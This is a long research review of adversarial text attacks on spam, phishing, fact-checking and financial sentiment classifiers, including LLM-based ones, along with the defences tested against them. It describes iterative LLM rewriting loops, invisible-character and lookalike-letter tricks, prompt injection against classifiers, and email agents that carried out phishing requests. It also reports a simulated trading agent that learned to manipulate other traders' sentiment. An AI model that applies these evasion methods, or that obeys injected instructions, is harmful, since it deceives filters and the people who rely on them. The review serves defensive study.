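In *SpaLLM-Guard*, Salman and Basta (2025) compared the two approaches on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate text messages. They fine-tuned only models with public weights. The table shows four of their six models.

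| Model | Spam missed, zero-shot | Legitimate blocked, zero-shot | Spam missed, fine-tuned | Legitimate blocked, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14.3% | 0.2% | – | – |
| DeepSeek (236B) | 15.4% | 0.8% | – | – |
| Mixtral (8×7B) | 8.1% | 16.8% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 1.6% | 52.6% | 9.5% | 0.04% |

Without fine-tuning, no model was accurate enough to use as a spam filter. GPT-4 missed one in seven spam messages, and Llama-2 blocked more than half of the legitimate ones. Fine-tuning made Mixtral accurate on both spam and legitimate messages.

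Fine-tuned language models were also better at detecting new spam. Salman and Basta trained Mixtral on a collection released in 2012 and tested it on spam reported between 2020 and 2023. It caught 81% of that spam, while five older kinds of model trained on the same collection caught 7% to 29%.

How well these classifiers perform depends heavily on the instructions they are given. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 87.4% to 97.6% with different examples and directions, and a prompt that helped one model often hurt another. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that email agents built on language models can fail more than 97% of the time under instructions chosen to make them fail. Two filters built on the same model may therefore be quite different targets if their instructions differ, and an outside attacker rarely knows those instructions.

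### Misspellings and invisible characters

Salman and Basta altered 300 spam messages in nine ways. Six of the changes are visible: putting a space inside a word, inserting, deleting or swapping letters, substituting a lookalike such as "0" for "o", and replacing a word with a similar one. They altered only common spam words, not links or phone numbers. The other three changes, which are hard or impossible to see, insert invisible characters, use letters from other alphabets that look Latin, or add control codes that display the text in a different order from the one a program reads.

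The next table gives the share of the 300 messages that each model caught, in percent.

| Model | Unaltered | Six visible changes (range) | Invisible characters | Foreign lookalikes | Reordered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 98.7 | 98.7–99.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| DeepSeek, zero-shot | 89.3 | 91.5–94.9 | 81.6 | 90.5 | 86.2 |
| Mixtral, zero-shot | 95.9 | 97.2–99.5 | 98.2 | 96.9 | 98.2 |
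| Mixtral, fine-tuned | 98.7 | 98.9–100 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 98.5 |

Only DeepSeek lost much accuracy, and only to invisible characters and reordering. Most visible changes made spam slightly easier to catch, perhaps because a model that still recognizes "fr3e" as "free" also treats the odd spelling as a sign of spam. Salman and Basta report that in an earlier study, the same changes cut the accuracy of older filters, including BERT, by more than 40%.

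The 300 messages contain no legitimate mail, so a model that called everything spam would score 100%. Llama-2 also scored high, but its results are nearly worthless as evidence for this reason. The results for GPT-4 and the fine-tuned Mixtral are more convincing because both models blocked no more than 1% of legitimate messages in the main test. Fine-tuning mostly removed Mixtral's false alarms and did little to increase its resistance.

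GPT-4 caught 85.7% of the 5,000 spam messages but 98.7% of the 300 that Salman and Basta say they drew from those 5,000 at random. Its detection rate on a random sample of that size should be within about four points of 85.7%. Either the 300 were unusually easy to detect or something else in the setup changed. Easy messages are harder to disguise because they start further from the decision boundary.

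These attacks also apply preset changes to a list of common spam words. An attacker who used a source model to find the most damaging changes might do better. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) argues that earlier research on text-message filters tested robustness too narrowly by concentrating on character changes.

### Good words and a short window

Tang and Li took the "magic words" for their attack on BERT and GPT-2 filters from a support vector machine, which served as the source model. The 11 words for the Enron mail include "kaminski", "enrononline" and "lokay". The table gives the percentage of Enron spam that each filter missed after two rounds of training.

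| Position of the 11 words | GPT-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| No words added | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Start of the message | 100 | 100 |
| After the first sentence | 32.8 | 34.5 |
| After the second sentence | 25.0 | 16.9 |
| After the third sentence | 10.2 | 13.1 |
| End of the message | 5.4 | 2.8 |

Tang and Li think that words near the start matter most because they affect how the model processes the rest. The filters' limit of 32 word pieces is a simpler explanation. It also fits the last row, since the filters would never process words at the end of a long email.

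The results in the middle rows are harder to dismiss because the filter still processed at least one sentence of spam and missed up to a third of the messages. But the words would be useless to most spammers because they come from the same Enron mail used to train the filters, and several look like names that would have little effect on other filters. The clearest lesson for developers is that a filter should process the whole message.

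### Spam rewritten by a language model

A language model can also reword the entire message. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) reported that phishing emails rephrased by language models lowered the accuracy of every detector it tested. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, went further and gave the rewriting model feedback. Their method gives one language model several jobs:

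1. The target model labels the message.
2. A reasoning model explains what probably led to the label.
3. A planning model turns the explanation into instructions for a rewrite.
4. A writing model follows the instructions.
5. A checking model scores how similar the rewrite is to the original, from 1 to 10.
6. If the target still answers "spam" or the similarity is too low, the process repeats with that feedback, for up to eight rounds.

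A simpler version leaves out steps 2 and 3 and only tells the writing model whether it succeeded. Sultana and colleagues tested both versions on 100 spam text messages and on 300 texts from a spam dataset that a user called Deysi published in 2023. They compared the two versions with an older method that asks a language model for preset changes, such as typos, synonyms or a paraphrase. They also tried prompt injection, in which the message tells the classifier what to answer. The table shows each attack's success rate, in percent, on messages the target had labelled correctly before the attack.

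| Attack | GPT-4o, text messages | GPT-4o, Deysi set | Llama-3-70B, text messages | Llama-3-70B, Deysi set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with explanations | 51.5 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 61.3 |
| Rewriting with simple feedback | 25.3 | 44.1 | 74.0 | 75.4 |
| Older preset rewriting | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Prompt injection | 0.0 | 0.7 | 38.1 | 67.3 |

The near-zero scores for preset rewriting agree with Salman and Basta's results. Changes rarely fool a model when they are chosen without using its responses. Most of the gain on the Deysi set came from feedback, since the explanations added only three points against GPT-4o. GPT-4o also resisted prompt injection, but *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) shows that instructions hidden in web content can mislead phishing detectors built on language models.

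Rewriting attacks don't always need feedback. In *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks Against NLP-Based Phishing Detectors* (2026), a university poster, a language model running on the researchers' own computer rewrote phishing emails as polished business prose, and the detector's catch rate fell from 99.7% to 88.0%. Sultana and colleagues found a much larger effect, though against a different detector.

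### Do the rewrites transfer?

Up to this point the method is a query attack, because the target's answers guide every round. Sultana and colleagues then saved the successful rewrites and gave them to a classifier that had not been involved. Of the Deysi rewrites that had fooled GPT-4o, 99.30% fooled it too. The end-to-end rate is:

0.4736 × 0.9930 ≈ 47%

GPT-4o labelled 285 of the 300 original messages correctly. About 135 rewrites fooled it, and about 134 of those also fooled the unseen classifier. For text messages, the transfer rate was 86.27% and the end-to-end rate was about 44%.

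These rates are far higher than those for word swaps, but the unseen classifier was an easy target. It was a general zero-shot pipeline rather than a trained spam filter, and it recognised only 90.16% of unaltered spam. If it would also have missed about 10% of the 135 originals, the attack did not cause about 13 of the errors, and the end-to-end rate falls to about 42%.

The correction might need to be larger. The accuracy of 90.16% equals 55 out of 61, and the attack fooled Llama-3-70B on 61 text messages. The accuracy may therefore come from those text messages, in which case it does not measure how often the pipeline recognised unaltered Deysi spam.

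The test also goes from a strong model to a weaker one, which is probably the easier direction. Texts crafted on BERT fooled LSTMs more often than the reverse, and the same may hold here. Sultana and colleagues had GPT-4o write messages to fool Llama-3-70B, with 47.8% success on the Deysi set, but Llama's answers guided the rewriting. They did not test texts crafted on one of these two models against the other, which would have been more informative.

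Many of the rewrites may be useless as spam because the writing model often replaced suspicious links, phone numbers and email addresses with placeholders. Sultana and colleagues point out that a spammer could put them back. But the classifier might then label the message as spam again, and the success rates don't account for that.

Some rewrites kept what the sender needs. One message urged the reader to call a number about a customer service announcement. Its rewrite was a polite notice about changes to a monthly subscription, with the same number. The pair scored only 0.29 out of 1 on an automatic similarity measure, but the rewrite would serve a spammer at least as well as the original.

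When Llama-3-70B rewrote texts using simple feedback, many of the results contained only fragments of the original, but the checking model, also Llama, still scored them as similar. That probably explains why the simpler method beat the more elaborate one on Llama. The 47% figure comes from GPT-4o with explanations, so this fault affects it less.

Cost is unlikely to deter attackers. The full method cost about seven cents per message with GPT-4o, and a spammer who finds one wording that works can send it to many people.

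### Three ways of catching the rewrites

Sultana and colleagues tested three defences. The first looks for text that a language model finds unlikely, which it measures by perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Gibberish such as "zoning tapping fiennes" has a much higher perplexity than ordinary prose.

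With the threshold set to flag at most 1% of clean texts, the test missed 97.8% of the Deysi rewrites that had fooled GPT-4o. Flagging one message in a hundred at random would have missed 99%, so the test was hardly better than chance. Measuring short stretches of each message separately caught none of the rewrites.

The second defence uses a language model to check whether someone has altered the text to mislead a classifier. It detected none of the same rewrites and wrongly flagged 5.9% of unaltered messages. The same approach caught every successful prompt injection it was tested on, with no false alarms. Unlike a prompt injection, a rewritten message contains no explicit command and looks like any other message.

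Paraphrasing each message with GPT-4o before the target classified it worked best, correcting the label for 25.2% of the Deysi rewrites and 21.6% of the text messages. On the Deysi set, that would lower the attack's success from 47% to about 35%. The gain is modest and requires an extra model call for every message. Sultana and colleagues do not report how often paraphrasing causes legitimate mail to be classified as spam.

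### Rewriting against systems with several stages

A deployed classifier may be one step in a longer pipeline. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) attacked four fact-checking systems that look up evidence for a political claim and then judge whether the claim is true. One agent, a language model that works in repeated steps, rewrites the claim. A second agent revises the first one's instructions after each failure. The agents receive only the system's "true" or "false" answer and have ten queries per claim.

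For comparison, Bethany and colleagues used four older attacks, including TextFooler, to craft adversarial texts against RoBERTa, then tested them on the same systems. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Fact-checker | Rewriting, revised instructions | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Best transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 40.3 | 35.9 | 2.2 |
| ICL | 30.4 | 20.1 | 3.9 |
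| Perplexity | 20.0 | 14.6 | 1.2 |
| ClaimBuster | 97.0 | 95.0 | 26.6 |

The first three systems use language models, and transferred word and character changes barely affected them. ClaimBuster, an older system that matches words, often answered that it lacked information about a reworded claim, which counted as an error.

The last column is weaker evidence that language models resist transfer than it appears, because the test limited the transferred attacks to ten queries of RoBERTa per claim. An attacker can query a model on their own computer as often as they like. SEP-Attack, which had no such limit on its source models, fooled language models far more often, though with ten submissions per text. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) also found substantial transfer from a small source model to seven language models, although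 they were classifying network traffic, not messages.

Bethany and colleagues argue that the gap comes mainly from rewriting whole sentences, since even the version with fixed instructions did far better than the older attacks. But that version also allowed ten tries against the real target, while the older attacks were developed only against RoBERTa. To separate the two advantages, they would have had to craft the rewrites on a source model too. They also didn't test whether a rewrite that fools one fact-checker fools another.

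The successful rewrites were 28% to 54% longer than the originals, harder to read, and full of hedging words such as "might" and "reportedly". Hedging can change whether a claim is true, so some of the systems' new verdicts may have been right. Human raters helped set the similarity limits but did not check the successful attacks.

The rewrites also had lower perplexity than the original claims, at 73 to 111 compared with 207. A filter that flags unusually high perplexity would therefore be more likely to flag the originals than the rewrites, which is consistent with its failure on rewritten spam.

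Undoing the added complexity worked better. When GPT-4o simplified each claim before the fact-checker read it, the attack's success rate fell from 30.4% to 10.6% on ICL and roughly halved on Verifact and Perplexity. The rewriting agents had no chance to adapt to the simplifier, so an attacker who knew about it might regain some of the lost success.

### Models released in 2026

No one appears to have published a test that uses one model to alter existing spam and then sends it to a language model released in 2026. The closest is *AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026), which studied email agents that read a message and choose what to do with it, such as reporting it, archiving it or replying.

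Tan and colleagues used one language model to write new phishing emails from a set of instructions, rather than altering old emails. A second model revised the instructions whenever a change made the target agent perform worse, and a third rejected instructions that produced unrealistic emails. They tuned the instructions separately on six agents, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, then used each set to write emails for the other five. Because they transferred writing instructions rather than fixed emails, the results do not give a transfer rate for individual texts.

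All six agents caught every phishing email from older public collections, but they differed on the tuned emails. Claude Sonnet 5 caught every tuned email, whichever agent was used for tuning, while Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi-K2.5 missed many and sometimes carried out the requests in them. Results varied more with the agent under attack than with the agent used for tuning, which suggests that some agents are easier to fool and that a close match between source and target matters less.

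Sonnet's perfect record came with false alarms. Tan and colleagues combine three measures into one score, where higher is worse for the agent:

J = 0.5(1 − D) + 0.3C + 0.2(1 − F₁)

D is the share of phishing emails the agent caught, and C is the share whose request it carried out. F₁ combines D with precision, the share of emails the agent set aside that were phishing. Sonnet's average score was 0.037. With D at 1 and C at 0, that score implies an F₁ of about 0.81 and a precision of about 69%, so roughly three in ten of the emails it set aside were legitimate. Setting an email aside can mean archiving it, which may do little harm.

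Tan and colleagues also built one general set of instructions from patterns in the tuned emails and tested it on nine more agents. Four of the agents caught fewer than 10% of the phishing emails and carried out more than 45% of the requests. GPT-5.4 caught 25% of these emails, but it caught all of the emails that relied on authority and urgency, the classic marks of phishing. Each batch seems to have held only about a dozen phishing emails, so one email changes a rate by about eight points, but the difference between 25% and 100% is too large for the small batches to explain.

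The more successful emails were written as if they belonged to work already under way. In one example, a supposed colleague discusses a database project and asks for an access token, which works like a password. The agent sees only the sender, subject, text and links of that email, so it cannot check whether the project or the colleague exists. A real mail service could at least look up the sender.

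## What is at risk when sentiment analysis is fooled?

A fooled sentiment classifier can push a product up a ranking, hide complaints from the company they are about, or trigger a bad trade. Researchers have measured the financial losses only in simulations, and no published study appears to have traced a real loss to text crafted to fool a sentiment model. In one simulation, altering one company's headlines on one day lowered a trading system's return by an average of 3.7 percentage points.

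### Who acts on the scores

Some sites rank films and products by sentiment, and many companies run classifiers over online conversations to learn what customers think of them. If the classifier counts complaints as praise, a company may take longer to notice a faulty product.

Trading firms score news, social posts and company reports, then buy or sell on the result. In a survey for *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026), 19 of 27 finance professionals said that such uses of AI were at least somewhat common in their industry. Private investors can now do something similar. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that the broker Robinhood lets customers connect AI agents that trade for them.

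Clumsy wording matters less in an attack on a sentiment classifier than in spam. A spammer needs a person to read the message and act on it, but someone attacking a sentiment classifier may need only the score, which often takes effect before anyone reads the text. The attack is harder to test, though, because a person who posts a review or a headline usually can't see how the classifier scored it, while a spammer can send test messages to his own inbox.

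Attackers also have different goals. A trader may want one headline misread on one day, while a seller who wants to shift the average over hundreds of reviews must fool the model many times.

### The first attacks on commercial services

In 2018, Li and colleagues tested TextBugger, a query attack, on nine online sentiment services, including those of Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, and on fastText, a model released by Facebook. Like TextFooler, TextBugger ranks words by deleting them, but it first submits each sentence separately to find the ones that express the opinion most strongly. For each important word, it tries four spelling changes and one substitute of similar meaning, and keeps whichever lowers the score most.

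On IMDB film reviews, the attack succeeded 66% to 100% of the time. Changing 1.2% of the words, or two or three in a typical review, made Amazon's service mislabel every review.

Li and colleagues then tested transfer by crafting adversarial texts on three models of their own (logistic regression, a CNN and an LSTM) and sending them to five of the targets. The table gives the results for IMDB, in percent.

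| Target | Success when queried directly | Success of transferred texts (range over three sources) | Ordinary errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 70.1 | 15.1–27.4 | 14.7 |
| IBM | 97.1 | 14.5–27.3 | 10.4 |
| Microsoft | 100 | 24.8–31.4 | 10.4 |
| Amazon | 100 | 19.0–25.1 | 24.7 |
| fastText | 85.4 | 18.8–25.3 | 13.3 |

On the shorter MR reviews, the transferred texts succeeded 16.5% to 39.5% of the time. The average was about 23% on both sets. These seem to be end-to-end rates, because each source model's score on its own texts is its usual success rate, not 100%.

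The last column is a reason for caution because Li and colleagues don't say whether they left out reviews that a service had already mislabelled. If they didn't, the attack added little or nothing to Amazon's ordinary errors. They probably left out at least some, since Microsoft's service mislabelled 32.5% of unaltered MR reviews, yet one set of transferred MR reviews fooled it only 17.7% of the time.

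A change in the texts' meaning is less of a concern here. People gave the original label to 94.9% of a sample of altered texts, compared with 95.5% of unaltered texts. They noticed only 30% of the errors the attack introduced.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the weaknesses in their next versions. But in 2026, Liu and colleagues still fooled Alibaba's and Google's services on most reviews, with up to ten tries per review.

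### Moving a product from 60% to 65%

Suppose a site's classifier labels 600 of a product's 1,000 reviews as positive, and the seller wants to raise the share from 60% to 65%. The seller needs 50 negative reviews to be labeled positive. If an altered review fools the classifier 20% of the time, close to the average in the TextBugger test, the seller has to alter 250 of the 400 negative reviews (50 / 0.2). Altering all 400 would change about 80 labels and raise the share to 68%.

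The obstacle is that sellers can't normally edit other people's reviews. They can post new ones, but then the attack backfires. If a seller posts n new reviews that read as complaints, and the classifier counts a share s of them as praise, the positive share becomes:

(600 + s·n) / (1,000 + n)

If s is 0.2, posting 250 such reviews lowers the share to 650 / 1,250 = 52%. The share rises only if s is above 0.6, the product's starting share.

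Ordinary fake praise works much better than altered complaints. The seller needs 143 fake reviews if the classifier labels all of them correctly, and 200 if it labels 90% correctly. If altered complaints counted as praise 75% of the time, the seller would need 500 of them, and shoppers would still read each one as a warning not to buy the product.

Computing costs hardly affect this comparison. TextBugger took between 5 and 134 seconds per IMDB review when attacking a commercial service directly, and crafting texts on one's own model is faster. With either method, a seller probably spends more on obtaining accounts and getting past the site's checks for fake reviews. The number of reviews is therefore a reasonable guide to relative cost, though it doesn't show the price of a fake review.

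A seller might use adversarial text to get fake praise past a classifier that detects fake reviews. The sentiment score would still be correct for the text, and the attack would resemble one on a spam filter.

Fooling the sentiment classifier itself makes more sense for someone who has to publish bad news but can choose the words, such as a public company reporting poor results.

### Company reports written for machines

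The simplest way to score the sentiment of a company report is to count its positive and negative words. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published word lists for finance, which became a standard tool for this. The lists are public, so a company can check a draft against them. If "decline" is on the negative list, for example, the company might write that sales "came in below last year's" instead.

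In *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) looked for signs that companies do this. They estimated how many machines read each company's filings by counting downloads from internet addresses that fetched filings in batches. They counted 360,861 such downloads of annual and quarterly reports in 2003 and about 165 million in 2016.

Companies that expected many machine readers began to avoid words on the new negative list only after it was published in 2011. Their use of negative words from an older, general-purpose Harvard list showed no similar drop. If their news had simply improved, words from both lists should have become rarer. Cao and colleagues later found supporting evidence around the arrival of BERT in 2018. The effect was stronger at companies that needed outside financing, which gain more from a good score, and at those less likely to be sued.

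This is the best evidence that people adapt real documents to sentiment software, but it concerns averages and doesn't show that any particular report misled an investor. Companies have long tried to present bad news gently, and softer words can also change how people understand the text.

Attacks transfer easily between systems that score sentiment with the same word list. Investors who count the same words in the same way get the same score, so a text that fools one of these systems fools them all. A company that wants to fool these systems doesn't have to train a source model, because it can use the list as one.

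In *Sentiment spin*, Leippold (2023) used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite negative financial sentences. The new versions fooled the word-counting method nearly 99% of the time, but BERT-type models remained robust. Avoiding the words that the first method counts therefore doesn't automatically fool a model that considers context.

A better attack did fool such models. Leippold and Turetken (2024), in *Battle of Transformers*, used GPT-4o to attack two models built for finance: FinBERT, a version of BERT, and the larger FinGPT. The newsletter writer tommijohnsen, in *How to Break a Financial Sentiment Model Without Changing What It Means*, describes the steps:

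1. GPT-4o writes 25 paraphrases of a sentence.
2. The attack computes how similar each paraphrase is to the original, once with GPT-4o's embeddings and once with the target's.
3. It divides the first similarity by the second and ranks the paraphrases by the result.
4. GPT-4o checks that the sentiment is unchanged, and the attack tries up to three candidates.

Suppose two paraphrases both have a similarity of 0.95 to the original text by GPT-4o's embeddings. If the target's embeddings give 0.90 for one and 0.60 for the other, the ratios of GPT-4o's similarity to the target's are about 1.06 and 1.58. The attack ranks the second paraphrase higher because the target represents it very differently from the original, while GPT-4o does not.

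FinBERT changed its label for 30% of sentences from a standard financial collection, and for 50% and 54% on two other sets. FinGPT changed its label for 22% on the first set and a little over 40% on the others. One weakness was the double negative, such as "narrowed its net loss", which is good news for a company. FinBERT switched its label to "negative" when the sentence said the loss "fell" instead.

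The kind of error matters to a trader. When fooled, FinGPT mostly changed its label from "positive" to "neutral", which would cancel a purchase. FinBERT more often changed its label to "negative", which could turn a purchase into a sale.

This attack needs the target model's embeddings. Anyone can get them for a public model such as FinBERT, but the reported results don't show whether the same paraphrases would fool a trading firm's private model. The check that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning also relies on GPT-4o, which may accept one that an investor would read differently.

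FinBERT can also miss a real change in meaning. Cioboata and Bildea (2026), in *Evaluating Semantic Insensitivity in Financial Sentiment Analysis*, replaced key terms with their opposites, such as "profit" with "loss", and left the numbers and company names unchanged. The attack succeeded against FinBERT in 90.85% of the sentences they judged suitable. The correct label changes while FinBERT's stays the same, so these are not adversarial texts in the usual sense. They suggest that a company could truthfully report a loss in phrasing typical of good news and still get a positive score.

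### Altered tweets and headlines

A trader could try to mislead other people's models by posting on social media. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* on three models that use tweets and past prices to predict whether a share price will rise or fall. Their data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016.

An attacker can't edit other people's tweets, so Xie and colleagues added a new one that quoted a real tweet with one word replaced. In their example, the new tweet replaced "filled" with "exercised" in the phrase "expected to be filled in on Tuesday", and the prediction changed from up to down.

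The better of the two attack methods changed 16% to 20% of correct predictions. Adding a tweet with a random word replacement changed 5% to 12%, so careful choice of the word accounted for only part of the effect. In a two-year simulation, an investor who started with $10,000 lost $3,200 more with the attack than without it. Even without the attack, the investor apparently lost about a quarter of the money, so the model was already a poor basis for trading.

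Xie and colleagues used each target model's gradients to choose the tweet and the word, and left attacks without access to the model for future work. IBM Research's *Manipulating stock prices with an adversarial tweet* quotes Dakuo Wang, one of the researchers, as saying that a manipulator doesn't need such access, but the experiment doesn't establish this. A wrong prediction alone also wouldn't manipulate a price, because many investors would have to make the same mistake.

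Rizvani and colleagues traced an attack's effects through a more complete trading system. The system traded ten large US stocks using an LSTM's price forecasts and FinBERT's sentiment scores for news headlines. Starting with $1 million, it earned 19.2% over 14 simulated months, compared with 7.9% without the news.

Each run of the simulation altered the headlines about one stock on one day, and the runs covered every possible stock and day. One attack replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, so that the system couldn't match the headline to the stock. The other added the words "losses and layoffs" in code that hides them from human readers. The Cyrillic letters kept the system from recognizing the company in 99% of headlines and lowered the final return by 3.7 points on average. The hidden words reversed the sentiment of 66% of headlines and lowered the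 return by 3.2 points.

The system averages the scores of all headlines about a stock each day, then averages those daily scores over a week. On August 1, 2024, for example, nine headlines covered the chip maker Nvidia. Hidden text in all nine moved the day's average from about 0.50 to −0.89 on a scale from −1 to 1, enough to shift the weekly average by 0.20. Reversing a single headline from 0.9 to −0.9 would have shifted it by only 0.03. To shift the weekly average much, the attacker would therefore need to alter most of a day's coverage of a large company, which may come from several publishers.

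The size of the losses is hard to generalise. News added 11.3 points to the return over the whole period, and losing one stock's headlines for one day wiped out almost a third of that on average. The simulation seems very sensitive to small disturbances, because one changed trade affects how much money is available for later ones. The lookalike letters changed the return by anything from a loss of 17.7 points to a gain of 4.6. Changing one trade at random in each simulation would have shown how much of the average loss was due to the attack.

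Rizvani and colleagues also replaced FinBERT with nine other models. The table shows three of them, with results in percent.

| Model | Company recognised, normal headlines | Company recognised, lookalike letters | Sentiment reversed by hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 90.0 | 0.9 | 65.6 |
| FinGPT | 93.2 | 12.8 | 84.0 |
| GPT-5 | 94.5 | 50.0 | 43.0 |
| O3 | 96.7 | 88.4 | 40.0 |

Lookalike letters did much more damage in sentiment analysis than in the spam tests, where GPT-4 still caught almost every message. One likely reason is that a spam message contains many clues, while a headline may identify the company only by its name.

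The same edits worked on many models, but the researchers didn't use a source model to make them. The edits work for the same reason as the hidden stories in phishing emails.

The hardest part of an attack may be getting the altered headline into the system. *tripping up sentiment indicators*, a post in the investment newsletter klementoninvesting, points out that funds read established news feeds, so an attacker would have to break into one. Rizvani and colleagues agree that tampering inside a large news vendor is unlikely. They consider a dishonest author or a compromised publisher more plausible, especially when traders collect headlines from public websites.

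The risk also depends on how a system combines news. *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* (2026) describes a system that merges related coverage into a summary before scoring it, so that a story doesn't gain influence just because many outlets repeat it. An attacker who floods the feed with copies of a story would gain less from such a system.

### Lying is easier

Making up news is simpler for an attacker who can post it. Wang and Saxena tested this on a trading agent built on GPT-4o-mini, using 15 US stocks and about 10,000 decisions. Fabricated information changed 62% of the agent's decisions. Vague claims that sentiment had turned were least effective, changing 51%, while concrete false facts reached 79%. Two short reports, one that a chief executive had been arrested and one that a finance chief had resigned after admitting fraud, changed the decision every time.

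Wang and Saxena wrote these texts once and never queried the agent. But removing a named source or a label such as "BREAKING" could cut the success rate from 100% to zero. Larger models helped only partly, since false facts still changed 93% of GPT-4o's decisions and GPT-5 did no better.

The researchers put the fake items straight into the agent's news, so these rates apply only if the agent's feed picks up the post. In a different experiment, summarised in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), 69% of fake items reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed the trade.

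A manipulator could profit by trading before a post meant to manipulate sentiment appears. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) let a trading agent in a simulated market write posts that other traders would see. The agent learned to increase its profit by manipulating their sentiment, though it did not have to disguise the posts from human readers.

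The documented cases of market manipulation also relied on plain lies. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The companies in the S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes. Xie and colleagues note that this was not an adversarial attack. People and machines both read the tweet as terrible news, which would have been correct if it had been true.

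Adversarial text is more useful than a lie to an attacker who must avoid making a false statement or who wants human readers to notice nothing. It would also be harder to trace. In the worst case that Rizvani and colleagues simulated, the trading system still made a profit of about 1.5%, and its owners could easily have blamed the market for the shortfall.

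## Which defences work against text crafted on another model?

Different defences stop different alterations, and none of them reliably stops a fluent rewrite. Removing invisible characters completely blocks attacks that rely on them and has almost no drawbacks. Other defences work against misspellings, added words or synonyms, but they usually make the classifier less accurate on ordinary text. In one test, a spam filter that nobody could fool by adding words labelled 82.6% of ordinary mail correctly, compared with 96.5% for a normal filter.

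Most tests of defences attack the defended model directly, so they don't measure transfer. Mathematical guarantees do cover transferred attacks, because if no text within certain limits can change the label, it doesn't matter which model the attacker used to write it.

### Cleaning the text before the model reads it

Normalisation converts a message to a standard form before tokenisation. In the loan emails that Microsoft tracked, "funding" arrived as "fun[invisible character]ding". A filter can undo this and similar tricks in three steps:

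1. Delete characters that don't appear on screen, which turns "fun[invisible character]ding" back into "funding".
2. Replace lookalikes with the letters they imitate, such as the 0 in "fo0lish" or a Cyrillic "а" in an English word.
3. Correct the spelling, so that "fundnig" becomes "funding".

If the first step works, the target model receives the original text, so the changes the attacker crafted on a source model have no effect.

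Deleting invisible characters can damage legitimate text. The flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a plain flag followed by invisible characters that spell a code, such as "gbwls" for Wales, so deleting them leaves only the plain flag. A filter can make an exception for these three sequences, or clean only the copy it gives the classifier and deliver the original. It should also record what it deleted, since the invisible characters are a warning sign.

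Replacing lookalike characters needs more care, because a rule that changed every Cyrillic letter would garble Russian mail, and one that changed every 0 would garble prices. Applying the rule only to words that mix alphabets, or letters and digits, avoids most of this damage. But it misses words like "peace", which a spammer can write entirely in Cyrillic letters.

Normalisation can't stop synonyms or rewriting. "Claim complimentary award" contains no strange characters or spelling mistakes, so there is nothing to clean.

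### Typos: guessing the word or grouping words

Spelling correction is the least reliable of the three steps because the program has to guess the intended word. "Aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt", and a wrong guess gives the classifier the wrong word.

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Robust Encodings* against an attacker who may make one typo in every word without changing its first or last letter. Even "the movie was miserable" has over 431 million such variants, and the attack tries only a small fraction of them. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on six language tasks, including sentiment analysis.

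| System | Ordinary text | Text with adversarial typos |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 |
| BERT trained on random typos as well | 83.1 | 12.2 |
| BERT with a spelling corrector | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1 | 73.4 |

Robust encodings, the method in the last row, give the same code to words that share a typo. For example, "at", "aunt" and their shared typo "aut" can all have one code, so the method doesn't need to guess which word the writer meant. The classifier learns from these codes instead of the words.

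Giving every word the same code would make typos harmless, but the classifier could no longer tell any two texts apart. Jones and colleagues therefore balance two aims:

Φ = γ · fidelity + (1 − γ) · stability

Stability is high when all the typos of a word lead to few codes. Fidelity is high when common words keep separate codes. The method starts with each of 100,000 words in its own group and merges groups as long as Φ improves. The researchers set γ to 0.3, which favours stability.

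The permitted typos of a text lead to only a few coded versions, so the researchers could usually test them all. For 66% of the film reviews in SST, there was only one version. Across the six tasks, the classifier was right on every permitted variant for 71.3% of texts. This figure is guaranteed, whereas a more thorough search for damaging typos might lower the accuracies under attack in the table.

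The guarantee covers a narrow set of changes. It excludes "fo0lish", because it assumes the attacker uses only letters, and it also excludes words with two typos or a space in the middle. Normalising the text first would handle some of these cases. The defence also caused a large drop in accuracy on ordinary text, of about ten points.

### Training on altered texts

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model, gives the altered texts their correct labels, trains the model on them and repeats the process. For the three simple filters compared earlier, this would mean training filters A and B on spam that contains "award", which filter D's training data already included.

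In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists adversarial training among the three most promising defences. Training against stronger attacks makes the model more resilient, but the method takes a lot of computing and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

Resistance to one kind of attack may not extend to another. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) tested FreeLB, a form of adversarial training that slightly shifts word embeddings in the direction that most increases the model's error. TextFooler still cut the trained model's accuracy from 97% to 51% on spam and from 94% to 10% on IMDB film reviews. CLARE, which can also add words, cut it only to 96% on spam and 73.5% on IMDB. TextFooler probably succeeded partly because replacing a word changes its embedding much more than the small shifts used in training.

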